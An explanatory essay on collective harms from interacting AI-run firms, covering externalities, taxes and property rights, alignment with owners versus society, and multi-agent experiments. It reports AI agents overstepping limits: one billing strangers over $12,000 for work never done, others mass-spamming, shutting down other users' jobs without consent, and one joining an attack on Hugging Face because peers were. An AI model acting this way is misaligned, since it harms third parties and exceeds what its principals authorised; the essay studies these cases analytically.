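# Collective harms from interacting automated firms, and whether taxes, quotas and property rights can correct them

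## How a firm pursuing profit can harm people outside it

An automated firm is a business in which AI agents or other programs make most of the operating decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge and whom to hire, while people own it or sit on its board. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a general instruction, then plans and carries out the steps on its own. Automated firms were few and small in late 2026, but they raise an old economic problem in a new setting. Even when every firm does what its owner wants, the firms together can produce a result that other people, or even the owners, would pay to avoid.

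Economists studied how firms harm outsiders long before computers, mostly with factories, smoke and rivers in mind. They call the unpriced part of the harm an externality, and textbooks focus on three remedies: a tax on the harmful activity, a limit on its quantity, and legal rights over which the parties can bargain. Whether any of these is needed depends on what counts as an externality, because much of the harm firms do to others wastes no resources. For example, a baker who loses customers to a competitor with lower prices is worse off, but few economists would tax the competitor.

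### Automated firms in late 2026

The owner of an automated firm is the person, company or group of shareholders that keeps the profit and can change the agents' instructions or shut them down. The owner need not keep track of what the agents do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that developers are moving towards increasingly general instructions, such as "go make $1 million", and that the last of OpenAI's five stages of AI development is systems that can function as whole organizations.

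Existing law leaves gaps in liability for harm done by automated agents. Someone who acts through an agent is ordinarily liable only for acts within the agent's authority, and few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control. Hadfield and Koh outline two ways to close the gap. A legislature could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company liable for it, or it could give agents legal personality, with assets of their own that a court can seize. An agent without such assets cannot pay taxes or damages, so these have to be collected from the people or companies behind it.

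Several groups have run trials of automated firms and published the accounts. In the most recent trial, Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, launched fifteen online businesses on November 30, 2026. Three models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card per business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists twelve sales in all and no profits, with losses ranging from $18 at Exhibit Volume to $503 at Same Day Funeral Programs. Revenue came to about $826 and combined losses to $2,742, before the cost of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without making a sale, with an average loss of $89.

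Shops and cafés run by AI agents have struggled too. In Stockholm, a Gemini agent named Mona has run a café since April 2026, ordering stock and hiring staff while people do the catering. Landymore (2026), citing the Associated Press in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café made $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona secured permits and set up accounts with wholesalers, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An agent named Luna manages a shop in San Francisco. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna lost track of the staff policy it had written, and in August it dismissed a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the shop was losing money in September,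 though its employees were content.

Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model manages an imaginary vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500. Real customers seem to explain much of the difference. Every sale in the November trial came through paid advertising, and Faisal notes that even the model that was best at selling turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with roughly 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

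An economy of automated firms is still a forecast, but a firm can harm other people without making money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from Hacker News, a technology forum, and emailed them so insistently that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many messages that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once.

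Andon Labs had banned unsolicited messages in its own November trial. An instruction only to make money includes no such rule, and a firm that adopts one on its own gives up a cheap way to look for customers.

### Private cost and social cost

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of this kind of problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what one more unit of an activity yields to the person undertaking it with what it yields to society, counting everyone's gains and losses. When factory smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry, for example, the owner does not count their loss. In today's terms, the private cost of a unit is what the person deciding on it pays, the social cost is what everyone together gives up, and the external cost is the difference. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that Pigou never used the word "externality",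 though his analysis captures the idea as economists now understand it. A firm can also create a benefit that nobody pays it for, as when others copy its discovery for free.

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the person or firm causing it neither pays for nor is paid for. Spam is a clear example. Sending another message costs the sender almost nothing. If each of the 2,797 messages in the Bottleneck Labs test took its recipient ten seconds to delete, strangers lost nearly eight hours in total, and those hours don't appear in any firm's accounts.

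The false invoices are a more mixed case. If someone had paid one, money would have moved from the victim to the firm. That would be a wrong, and the law treats it as one, but the money would still exist. The time that strangers spent working out whether they owed anything was lost, and nobody gained it. Economists call a net loss of value, as opposed to a transfer between parties, a deadweight loss. Corrective remedies for externalities aim to reduce deadweight loss. Who ought to hold the money is a separate question, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on the size of the waste.

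### Ten firms and one resource

In a small numerical example, ten automated firms draw on the same resource, such as water from a river. A firm that uses q units makes a profit of aq − q²/2, where a measures how valuable the resource is to that firm. Because of the squared term, each further unit adds less profit than the one before. At a level of use q, a small increase adds a − q per unit. For five firms a is 12, and for the other five it is 8. Each unit a firm uses costs nearby residents 4.

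Left alone, a firm keeps adding units until the next one brings in nothing, which happens when q equals a. Five firms therefore use 12 units each and the other five use 8 each, for a total of 100. The residents' cost of 4 doesn't affect these amounts because no firm pays it.

Two terms from game theory describe what the firms are doing. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. Using a units is dominant here because a firm's profit depends only on its own use. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own, and ten firms that each use a units are in one. A Nash equilibrium can also exist without dominant strategies. If heavy pumping by one firm lowered the river and raised the others' pumping costs, the best amount for each firm would depend on how much the others took. No firm would have a dominant strategy,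 but there could still be a combination of amounts at which no firm could gain by changing only its own. Neither term implies that the outcome is good.

The combined outcome for firms and residents is best when each firm stops where the value of another unit to the firm equals the harm to residents, so that a − q = 4. The five firms with the higher value of a then use 8 units each, and the other five use 4 each.

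| | Unregulated | Best outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use by each firm with a = 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Use by each firm with a = 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total use | 100 | 60 |
| Profit of all ten firms | 520 | 440 |
| Cost to residents | 400 | 240 |
| Profit minus cost to residents | 120 | 200 |

The deadweight loss is 80, the difference between the two figures in the last row. The last four units that each firm takes add 8 to its profit, because the value of each successive unit falls from 4 to nothing, but they cost the residents 16. Each of the ten firms therefore causes a net loss of 8.

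No firm in the example has made a mistake. An agent that limited itself to 8 units on its own initiative would reduce its owner's profit by 8, and a mistrustful owner might well replace it. A complete ban on using the resource would be worse than having no rules, because it would reduce the total for firms and residents from 120 to zero.

In this example, the firms harm only the residents. Suppose instead that the cost of 4 per unit falls on the ten firms in equal shares of 0.4, so that they harm one another. Each firm considers only its own share, so its dominant strategy is to use a − 0.4 units, and total use falls only to 96. A firm with a = 12 then earns 33.52, and a firm with a = 8 loses 6.48. If all of them cut back to 8 and 4 units respectively, they would earn 40 and 0. Every owner would be better off by 6.48, but no firm gains by cutting back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma,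 in which dominant strategies lead the players to an outcome they all like less than another available one.

### When a remaining harm is still a problem

Even in the best outcome, the residents bear a cost of 240. If the firms pay nothing, their private cost is still below the social cost, in Pigou's terms, which raises the question of whether the remaining harm needs further correction.

James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine took this up in a 1962 article called *Externality*. They start from a broad notion. An external effect exists when one person's well-being depends on something under another person's control, which they write as u = u(X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ, Y₁): the X's are activities that the person controls, and Y₁ is an activity that somebody else controls. Almost everything in social life meets that description, down to the colour of a neighbour's front door. So they narrow it.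 The effect is potentially relevant if the affected person wants the other to behave differently. It is "Pareto-relevant" if the activity could change in a way that makes the affected person better off without making the acting person worse off, with payments between them allowed. (Vilfredo Pareto was the Italian economist who judged changes by whether anyone loses.)

In the example, at 100 units the residents would pay up to 4 to have a firm give up its last unit, which is worth almost nothing to the firm. Both sides could gain from a deal, so the externality is Pareto-relevant. At 60 units, the last unit is worth 4 to the firm, and giving it up is worth 4 to the residents. No payment could leave both sides better off, so no waste remains, though the residents still suffer and may have a strong moral claim to compensation.

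Faivre and Cen note that no definition of an externality is universally accepted. They use a common one, uncompensated costs to third parties that market prices do not reflect. This is a sensible test for whether an externality exists, but Buchanan and Stubblebine's stricter condition is the one that matters for deadweight loss.

### Harm that works through prices

A firm can make people it never deals with poorer by changing market prices. Tibor Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) distinguishes two ways in which one firm's activity can affect another. It can change what the other firm can physically produce with given inputs, as when an upstream plant pollutes the water that a brewery needs. Economists call this a real, or technological, effect. A pecuniary effect changes only the prices at which the other firm buys and sells.

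Pecuniary effects, which reach people through market prices, are treated separately from other harms because their gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a new data centre, a building full of computers for running AI models, raises the market price of electricity by one cent per kilowatt-hour. Households that buy ten million kilowatt-hours pay $100,000 more, and the generating companies receive $100,000 more. The households have good reason to be angry, but the gains and losses from the price change sum to zero, and the higher price is a useful signal to everyone who uses electricity that it has become scarcer. Pecuniary effects can also benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI shopping agents that choose imperfectly for their users push market prices down, perhaps by enough to leave consumers better off despite the agents' mistakes.

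The gains and losses from a price change are sure to cancel only when markets work ideally, as Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in their 1986 paper *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. Where lenders cannot observe how honest a borrower is, or insurers how careful a customer is, prices do not just divide money between buyers and sellers. They also affect who takes part in a market, how careful people are and how much credit they can get. Traders don't take these effects into account, and the effects need not sum to zero.

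Suppose firms can borrow no more than the resale value of their machines. Several competitors automate and sell their old equipment, which lowers the resale price. The buyers gain what the sellers lose from the lower price. But another firm, which has sold nothing, can now borrow less and has to abandon a project that would have cost 100 and returned 130. Its lost profit of 30 is not offset by a gain to anyone else.

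Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that in such economies there are in general taxes and subsidies that would make some people better off and no one worse off, even if the government has no more information than market participants do. The theorem is of limited use as a guide to policy, because all real markets are imperfect to some degree, so almost any price effect might justify a tax or subsidy, and the proof doesn't show which tax would help or how large it should be. But it does show that a harm can't be dismissed merely because it came through a price.

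Data centres show how complicated this is in practice. AEP Ohio, an electricity company, told its residential customers to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Faivre and Cen treat such increases as strongly suggestive of an externality, but some of this one is surely pecuniary, the ordinary result of more buyers wanting the same electricity. Their better evidence is the way utilities recover their costs. A utility builds capacity for the demand it expects from data centres. If that demand fails to appear, regulators may let the utility spread the bill over all its customers, including households whose own use never changed. The data centre's operator therefore doesn't bear the full cost of the capacity it reserves, and so reserves too much. That is a real misuse of resources, as are the changes in water pressure reported by people living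 near some data centres. Ohio's regulator seems to have seen the problem this way, and now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to twelve years, whether they use it or not.

### Three cases that test the definition

Automated firms will cause a lot of hardship that is hard to classify. The easiest case is probably a rival that loses business to a lower price. Suppose an old print shop sells 100 posters a week at 10 each. They cost 8 to make, so it earns 200. An automated shop opens that can make them for 5, charges 7 and takes all the customers. The old shop loses its 200, the customers save 300 and the new shop earns 200. Together, the customers and the two shops are better off by 300, which equals the saving in production costs. The old shop's owner suffers a real loss, but it is a pecuniary effect, meaning one that works through prices,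 and a tax on undercutting would eliminate the gain of 300.

The new shop can cause a net loss if its savings come from shifting costs onto others. Suppose each of its posters uses a unit of the shared resource and costs the residents 4. The gain of 300 then becomes a loss of 100, though the remedy is still to charge for the resource and leave the price war alone. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that there can also be a loss when too many firms enter a market in which the existing ones charge more than their costs. If a newcomer with no cheaper or better product spends 150 a week on premises to take 200 in profit from its rivals, its owner gains 50 but everyone together loses 150. If AI agents make it very cheap to open a business, each such entry will waste less, but there may be many more entries.

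The case of a worker replaced by software is harder to judge. Faivre and Cen say that the substitution of machines for labour is "not itself an externality", and in a well-functioning labour market they are right. Suppose a worker costs a firm $50,000 a year, of which $15,000 goes to taxes and $35,000 to the worker, and software can do the job for $40,000. If the worker starts an equally good job the next day, the firm gains $10,000 and nobody loses.

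Now suppose that the worker spends a year unemployed and values the free time at $5,000. The firm still gains $10,000, but the worker loses $30,000 and the treasury $15,000, so the net loss is $35,000. In an ideal market this could not happen, since the worker would have offered to stay for less than the price of the software. Fixed pay scales, the slow search for new work, and taxes on labour but not on programs all hinder that offer. The dismissal is the same in both versions, and whether it causes a net loss depends only on the state of the labour market, as Greenwald and Stiglitz's theorem would lead one to expect.

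Faivre and Cen argue that AI may devalue the same skills in many occupations at once, which makes it harder to change jobs, and that payroll tax revenue falls just as more people need public support. They don't separate losses to society as a whole from transfers between people. An unemployment benefit moves money from taxpayers to the unemployed and destroys nothing by itself, whereas the work a skilled person could have done during a year of unemployment is lost. Some economists would also count the sales other firms lose because displaced workers have less to spend.

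The last case is a harm that the victim could easily have avoided. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected that Pigou's followers always asked how to restrain the party that caused the damage, as though only one party did. In one of his examples, an English lawsuit of 1879, a confectioner had used noisy machinery for many years without troubling anybody, until the doctor next door built a consulting room against the shared wall. The harm depended on both the machinery and the consulting room. Protecting the doctor would hurt the confectioner, so Coase thought the useful question was which harm was greater.

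In the example of the ten firms, suppose the residents can buy a filter that costs 50 in total and removes the harm completely. They will buy it, because the harm would otherwise cost them 400. The firms can then use their 100 units, and the total comes to 520 − 50 = 470, compared with 200 when use was restricted to 60. The residents still have a grievance over the 50, but the benefit of cutting the firms' use would no longer justify the cost, so the externality is no longer Pareto-relevant. The harm of 4 per unit in the original example has to mean the harm that remains after the residents have taken every precaution that costs less than it saves.

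Victims may choose to protect themselves even when it would be cheaper for the firms to use less. If the filter cost 350, the residents would still buy it to avoid a cost of 400, and the total would be 170. That is below 200, so it would be better for the firms to use less and for nobody to buy a filter. A harm can therefore seem to disappear because the victims have all paid to avoid it, even though part of what they paid is waste.

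These calculations also depend on the source of the harm staying the same while the victims protect themselves. Unlike a river, the agent in the Bottleneck Labs test, Qwen 3.8, changed its behaviour. Email providers blocked it, which cheaply protected everyone on its mailing list, but it then sent invoices to strangers, who needed a different defence.

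## Aligned with the owner, not with everyone affected

Bottleneck Labs voided Qwen 3.8's invoices immediately, so the agent clearly had not done what its owner wanted, and a more faithful agent would not have sent them. But some owners would be happy for an agent to email thousands of strangers, and making the agent more faithful to those owners would not protect the strangers.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The operator of an automated firm is usually its owner, so an agent aligned with the owner is directly aligned. The two standards differ when there are externalities, because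 a directly aligned agent considers costs to others only as far as its owner does.

A program's behaviour may not show which standard it has failed. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer called Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network and also polarises their politics. In one version, Mark gave the system too narrow a goal and is dismayed by the result, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, he learns about the polarisation and carries on, so the system is doing what he wants and the failure is only social. Some definitions of alignment cover only the operator's wishes. Under Paul Christiano's, for example, an AI is aligned with a person, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano and Andrew Critch, both AI researchers, have disagreed about whether collective harm by obedient agents is an alignment problem.

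Social alignment is harder to define because a society has no single set of wishes. In principle, a social welfare function could score every outcome. In the example of the ten firms, where each unit costs the residents 4, the best total is 60 units if everyone's gains and losses count equally, but only 20 if the residents' money counts double. Korinek and Balwit recall Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under a few mild conditions, no method of combining individual rankings always produces a consistent social ranking, unless one person decides everything. They therefore use a weaker definition, under which a system is socially aligned if it never goes against a choice on which society broadly agrees. A firm whose agents take a rival's customers through ordinary competition can still be socially aligned, because most societies accept such losses.

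### The argument, premise by premise

The case that obedient agents can do collective harm rests on four premises:

1. Each agent serves its owner.
2. The owner's interest leaves out some of the costs that the firm's choices put on others.
3. Those choices affect the other firms, or people outside all of them.
4. No binding agreement or rule makes up for what the owners leave out.

If all four hold, the agents together can produce a result that outsiders or the owners do not want, though no agent has disobeyed.

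*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this mathematically, using games in which people delegate their choices to agents that interact with one another. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act as the person it represents would like, and a cooperation failure occurs when the agents do not work well together. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a passenger, and a coast road, worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each passenger by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. If each car is perfectly aligned with its passenger, both take the motorway, because it is better whatever the other car does, and each passenger gets 3. If one car had taken the coast road, the passengers would have had 8 between them instead of 6, but the one on the coast road would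 have had only 2 and would have needed a payment or a promise to take turns to agree to it.

The loss can be much larger than this. Suppose two owners each receive 100 if both their agents cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, its owner gets nothing and the other owner gets 101. Each agent earns its owner 1 more by not cooperating, whatever the other agent does, so both owners end up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost the whole difference between the best and worst possible results even when they control their agents perfectly and the game has only one Nash equilibrium. Such games exist, but how often real firms play them is an empirical question.

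### Four different problems

Harm to outsiders, harm to the owners, poor coordination and disobedience can all look like "AI firms making a mess". They need different cures.

In the original example of the ten firms, the harm falls on outsiders. The firms use 100 units, the residents lose 400, and the owners have no complaint. Neither more obedient agents nor better communication between the firms would help the residents.

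An owner has a reason to correct an agent that disobeys. Suppose a firm earns the most by using 12 units, but its agent uses 14 because it has confused growth with profit. The firm's profit falls from 72 to 70, and the residents lose another 8. The owner will want the agent to cut back to 12 units but no further, even though the best amount for everyone together is 8 units.

In a coordination failure, everyone would prefer a different outcome, and nobody would want to leave it once they had reached it. Suppose the ten firms trade with one another, and each earns 6 if they all use an old data format or 10 if they all use a new one. A firm that uses a different format from the rest earns nothing. No firm using the old format will switch alone, so they may all keep it for years. Announcing a switch would be enough to move them if they all believed the announcement, and no one would have to enforce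 it.

When firms harm one another, an announcement is not enough. In the version of the example where each unit used costs each of the ten firms 0.4, the firms use 11.6 or 7.6 units each. Under joint restraint they would use 8 or 4, and every owner would be 6.48 better off.

A firm that cuts its use by 3.6 units on its own loses 6.48 and saves each of the other nine firms 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.44. If all ten agree to make the same cut, each loses 6.48 from its own cut and saves 9 × 1.44 = 12.96 from the others' cuts, for a net gain of 6.48. But a firm that breaks the agreement while the others keep it gains the whole 12.96. Six firms could profit from cutting back without the other four, but each would gain only 0.72, while each of the other four would gain 8.64.

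Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe AI companies in a similar position. Each might prefer to spend more on safety but fears falling behind the others. They argue that cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other, if all gain a lot from it, if a company loses little when others fail to reciprocate, if cheating brings little advantage, and if everyone suffers badly when nobody cooperates. In the river example, the gain from joint restraint, the loss from restraint alone and the extra profit from cheating are all 6.48, so these conditions do little to favor cooperation, which therefore depends heavily on trust.

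### Owners who care about others

Many owners care about the harm their firms cause. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that people who hold shares also buy electric cars and free-range chicken, and ask why they would want their companies to behave worse than they do themselves. Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals. This makes sense for charity, since a shareholder can give money away as well as a company can, but less sense when the profit and the damage come from the same act. The last four units that a firm takes from the river add 8 to its profit and cost the residents 16, so its shareholders can't repair the damage with the extra profit.

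In Hart and Zingales' model, each shareholder gives the damage d a weight λ between 0 and 1, and votes for the cleaner option if its profit is higher than the dirty option's profit minus λd. For example, a firm might earn 72 by using 12 units and 64 by using 8. The cleaner option costs 8 in profit and prevents damage of 16, so a shareholder votes for it if λ is more than one half. The vote can therefore pass without any shareholder giving the damage full weight.

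A takeover can defeat such a majority. Suppose investors value the company at 64 because they expect restraint. A bidder interested only in money offers 68 and says that anyone who refuses will have to sell for less once the bid succeeds. Each shareholder is too small to decide the outcome and so feels hardly responsible for it. Selling at 68 is better for each of them whether the bid succeeds or fails. The new owner goes back to 12 units, which raises the company's value to 72, and gains 4. Buying a company to reform it loses money, because the buyer pays 72 for a company that is worth 64 after the reform. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". American law now obstructs most bids of this kind, but Hart and Zingales suspect that the drift persists partly because boards wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise market value.

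In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) report a dramatic increase in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, sometimes for steps that may reduce a company's market value. In an automated firm, however, someone would have to ask shareholders what they want and put the answer into the agents' instructions. An agent told only to maximise profit will use 12 units even if every shareholder would have voted for 8.

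### Owners who hold shares in the firms they harm

Selfish owners may also want restraint if they own part of the firms that suffer. Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, argue that investors with diversified portfolios want each company to maximise the value of the portfolio rather than its own value, which means taking account of harm to the other companies in it. If every owner held an equal stake in all ten firms, they would all favour 8 and 4 units when the firms harm one another.

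If each agent gave the other nine firms' profits only half as much weight as its own firm's, it would count a cost of 0.4 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 2.2 per unit. Total use would fall from 96 to 78, and three quarters of the waste would disappear, because the first units cut are those that add least to profit.

Overlapping ownership is now widespread in the United States. The share of public companies with an institutional investor that also held at least 5 percent of a rival rose from below 10 percent in 1980 to about 60 percent in 2014, according to *Common ownership, institutional investors, and welfare*. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2019) extends the argument from single industries to the whole stock market. Large institutions own shares in nearly every public company, so they have reason to limit any harm that one of their companies does to the rest.

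This is probably the best argument that owners will solve the problem themselves, but it covers only harm to firms in the portfolio. If one fund owned all ten firms in the original example, the firms would still use 100 units, because the residents' loss doesn't appear in the fund's accounts. The same incentive can lead companies to compete less on price, which benefits the fund at the customers' expense. The argument also assumes that the shared owner influences what the firms do, which a fund doesn't do if it never looks at their agents' instructions.

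### What automation adds

The four premises also apply to firms run by people, which have polluted rivers for centuries. Automation may still make the harm worse, mainly because it removes people who sometimes put other things ahead of profit.

Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, while designers can in principle build agents that never shirk. Such agents are good for owners, but outsiders sometimes benefit when workers shirk. A manager who leaves the twelfth unit in the river, whether because the neighbours complained or to avoid the work, costs the owner 0.5 and saves the residents 4. Askell and colleagues call the purely profit-seeking company an abstraction, since companies consist of people who care what their products do, and employees of technology companies have protested about it. Korinek and Balwit point out that social norms reach a corporation only through the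 people in it. A firm with hardly any employees therefore has few people who could feel ashamed of what it does.

Developers could build the norms into the agents instead. Korinek and Balwit think society should increasingly impose norms on AI systems directly, as well as on their operators, because this can make the norms easier to enforce. For example, bias is easier to establish in a lending algorithm than among many individual loan officers. An agent with such norms would sometimes refuse its owner's instructions, so the premise that each agent serves its owner would no longer fully hold.

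Another difference is that many firms may run copies of the same model. As Hadfield and Koh observe, copied agents make correlated mistakes, which do not cancel out. Suppose each of the ten agents misjudges the value of the resource, a, by 2, either up or down. If the errors are independent, total use will typically be about 6 units away from 100. If all ten agents make the same error, total use will be 120 or 80, so a shared overestimate would empty a river that runs dry at 110.

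Speed leaves people less time to step in. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in about 15 minutes, and Hadfield and Koh judge that automated trading probably made the fall worse. The crash came from many systems reacting to one another in a fragile market. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* points out that no algorithm was designed to cause it.

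Automation can also reduce these harms. If AI makes large organisations easier to run, a few big firms may replace many small ones. A single firm that owned all ten businesses would bear the whole cost of 4 when they harm one another, so it would limit its use of automation out of self-interest. Programs can also make commitments that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. One such program cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. An owner who switches to a greedier program loses the other side's cooperation, and so gains nothing by switching. This could replace a binding agreement between the owners, but it leaves out the residents, who have no program taking part.

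### Whether socially aligned agents would last

Developers could in principle make agents socially aligned from the start, but those agents would have to survive among others that are not. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which some machines tend to produce more machines instead of goods for people. If buyers cannot reliably tell these machines from ordinary ones, the self-reproducing machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, assumes there is no human control and asks whether the agents could keep one another aligned.

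Chassang's agents are farmers. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farmer can make beer only by trading with a grower of the other crop. Each farmer gives part of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. In each round some farms die, and the farms that invest most are most likely to take over the vacant land and pass on their principles. Generosity to humans therefore slows the spread of generous principles. The farmers' one defence is to read a potential partner's principles before trading and refuse to trade.

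Farmers who share with humans and trade with everyone die out, since selfish farmers trade just as often and invest more. Refusing to trade with selfish farmers is not a lasting solution either. A farmer who shares but never checks its partners does just as well as one who checks, so checking can fade away, and then sharing does too. To last, the rule must also exclude farmers who do not enforce it. Chassang's "norm enforcers" share, and refuse to trade with anyone who does not share or does not hold the same rule. If they give away half their beer and selfish farmers make up a fraction u of the population, an enforcer can expect to invest (1 − u)/2 and a selfish farmer u. The enforcers therefore grow faster as long as u is below one third, which prevents a few selfish newcomers from getting established.

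In a small population with ongoing random changes, however, selfish farmers will sooner or later pass one third by chance. Enforcers then have to exceed two thirds to recover, which is much less likely. Chassang proves that when changes are rare, the enforcers' long-run average share is at most (1 − s)^(N−1), where s is the fraction of their beer they give away and N is the number of farms. With ten farms and enforcers who give away half their beer, this limit is less than 0.2 percent.

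Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. After each round, the model revised each farm's written principles based on that farm's results. All the farms in a run began with the same principles, including one to give humans at least half the beer. A fourth, "pragmatic" set of principles relaxed both the sharing and the trade restrictions when sharing became rare. The table shows averages over ten runs.

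| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share, trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, refuse partners who don't | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Share, also refuse partners who aren't selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The strictest rule hardly increased how much beer humans received, because it blocked so many useful trades. The pragmatic farmers did best, but sharing declined among them too. Under the other three sets of principles, sharing had fallen to about 6 percent by the last twenty rounds. The farms' promises to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth, though the farms seldom became openly selfish.

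These results are a warning about the direction of change more than its speed, because Chassang made farms die and principles change unusually fast to save money. The farmers' defence also depends on principles that others can read and that actually govern behaviour, and on production staying spread among many firms. One giant farm growing both crops could make beer without anyone's consent. The model also leaves out owners, who might notice the drift and reverse it, or might want it.

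Chassang sees something similar in a recent attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents spread ideas through a shared message board, and reports do not suggest that they copied themselves, as successful farms do in the model. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another read about the attack on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join.

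## Experiments with AI agents that serve different people

In most experiments on collective harm, each agent serves a particular user, whereas Chassang's farms had no owners. The agents share a resource too limited to meet all their demands. Some of the resulting losses are externalities. In other cases the agents also fail their own users, by doing nothing or by all making the same mistake. A charge for harm might correct the externalities, but it would do little to change the behavior of an agent that already ignores an easy gain.

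### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that handles all users' requests with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The study tested five models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. In one of these scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The researchers describe their deadlines and what will happen if they miss them, and the agents have to judge which jobs matter most. Agents can start jobs, message one another and shut down any job, including other users' jobs.

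The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the maximum the budget could have produced. Separate agents running Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent, while a coordinator running the same model scored 64 percent. Separate agents that could not send messages scored 7 percent.

Two other settings produced smaller gaps. In the merge queue, four programmers' agents compete for test machines before a software release. In the clinic, agents seek urgent appointments for patients when the calendar is full. The table gives the percentage of the best possible value for the first two settings, and the percentage of successful bookings for the clinic.

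| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

Selfishness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap in the token budget. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues link the lower scores of larger teams to this inactivity, to late starts, and above all to tokens spent on jobs that never finished. An agent that never submits its user's jobs is not owner-aligned, so this loss does not come from obedient agents harming one another.

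GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's. The harm to a user who loses a job is an externality, yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. When the jobs need nearly three times the budget, not all of them can run, and replacing a trivial job with an urgent one raises the total. The interference may therefore have reduced the deadweight loss while wronging the person whose job disappeared. Nobody had settled in advance whether that person had a right to the tokens.

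The best remedy for the token budget was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams of every size did better with a lead than without one, whether the lead had sole control over the jobs or could only give advice. Teams of four and eight with a lead and instructions to rank jobs by value outscored the coordinator. Advice would not restrain agents determined to take all they could for their own users, so its success suggests that the teams mostly lacked somebody to set priorities. In the merge queue, leaderless teams of Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well as the best teams with a lead, which reached 97 percent.

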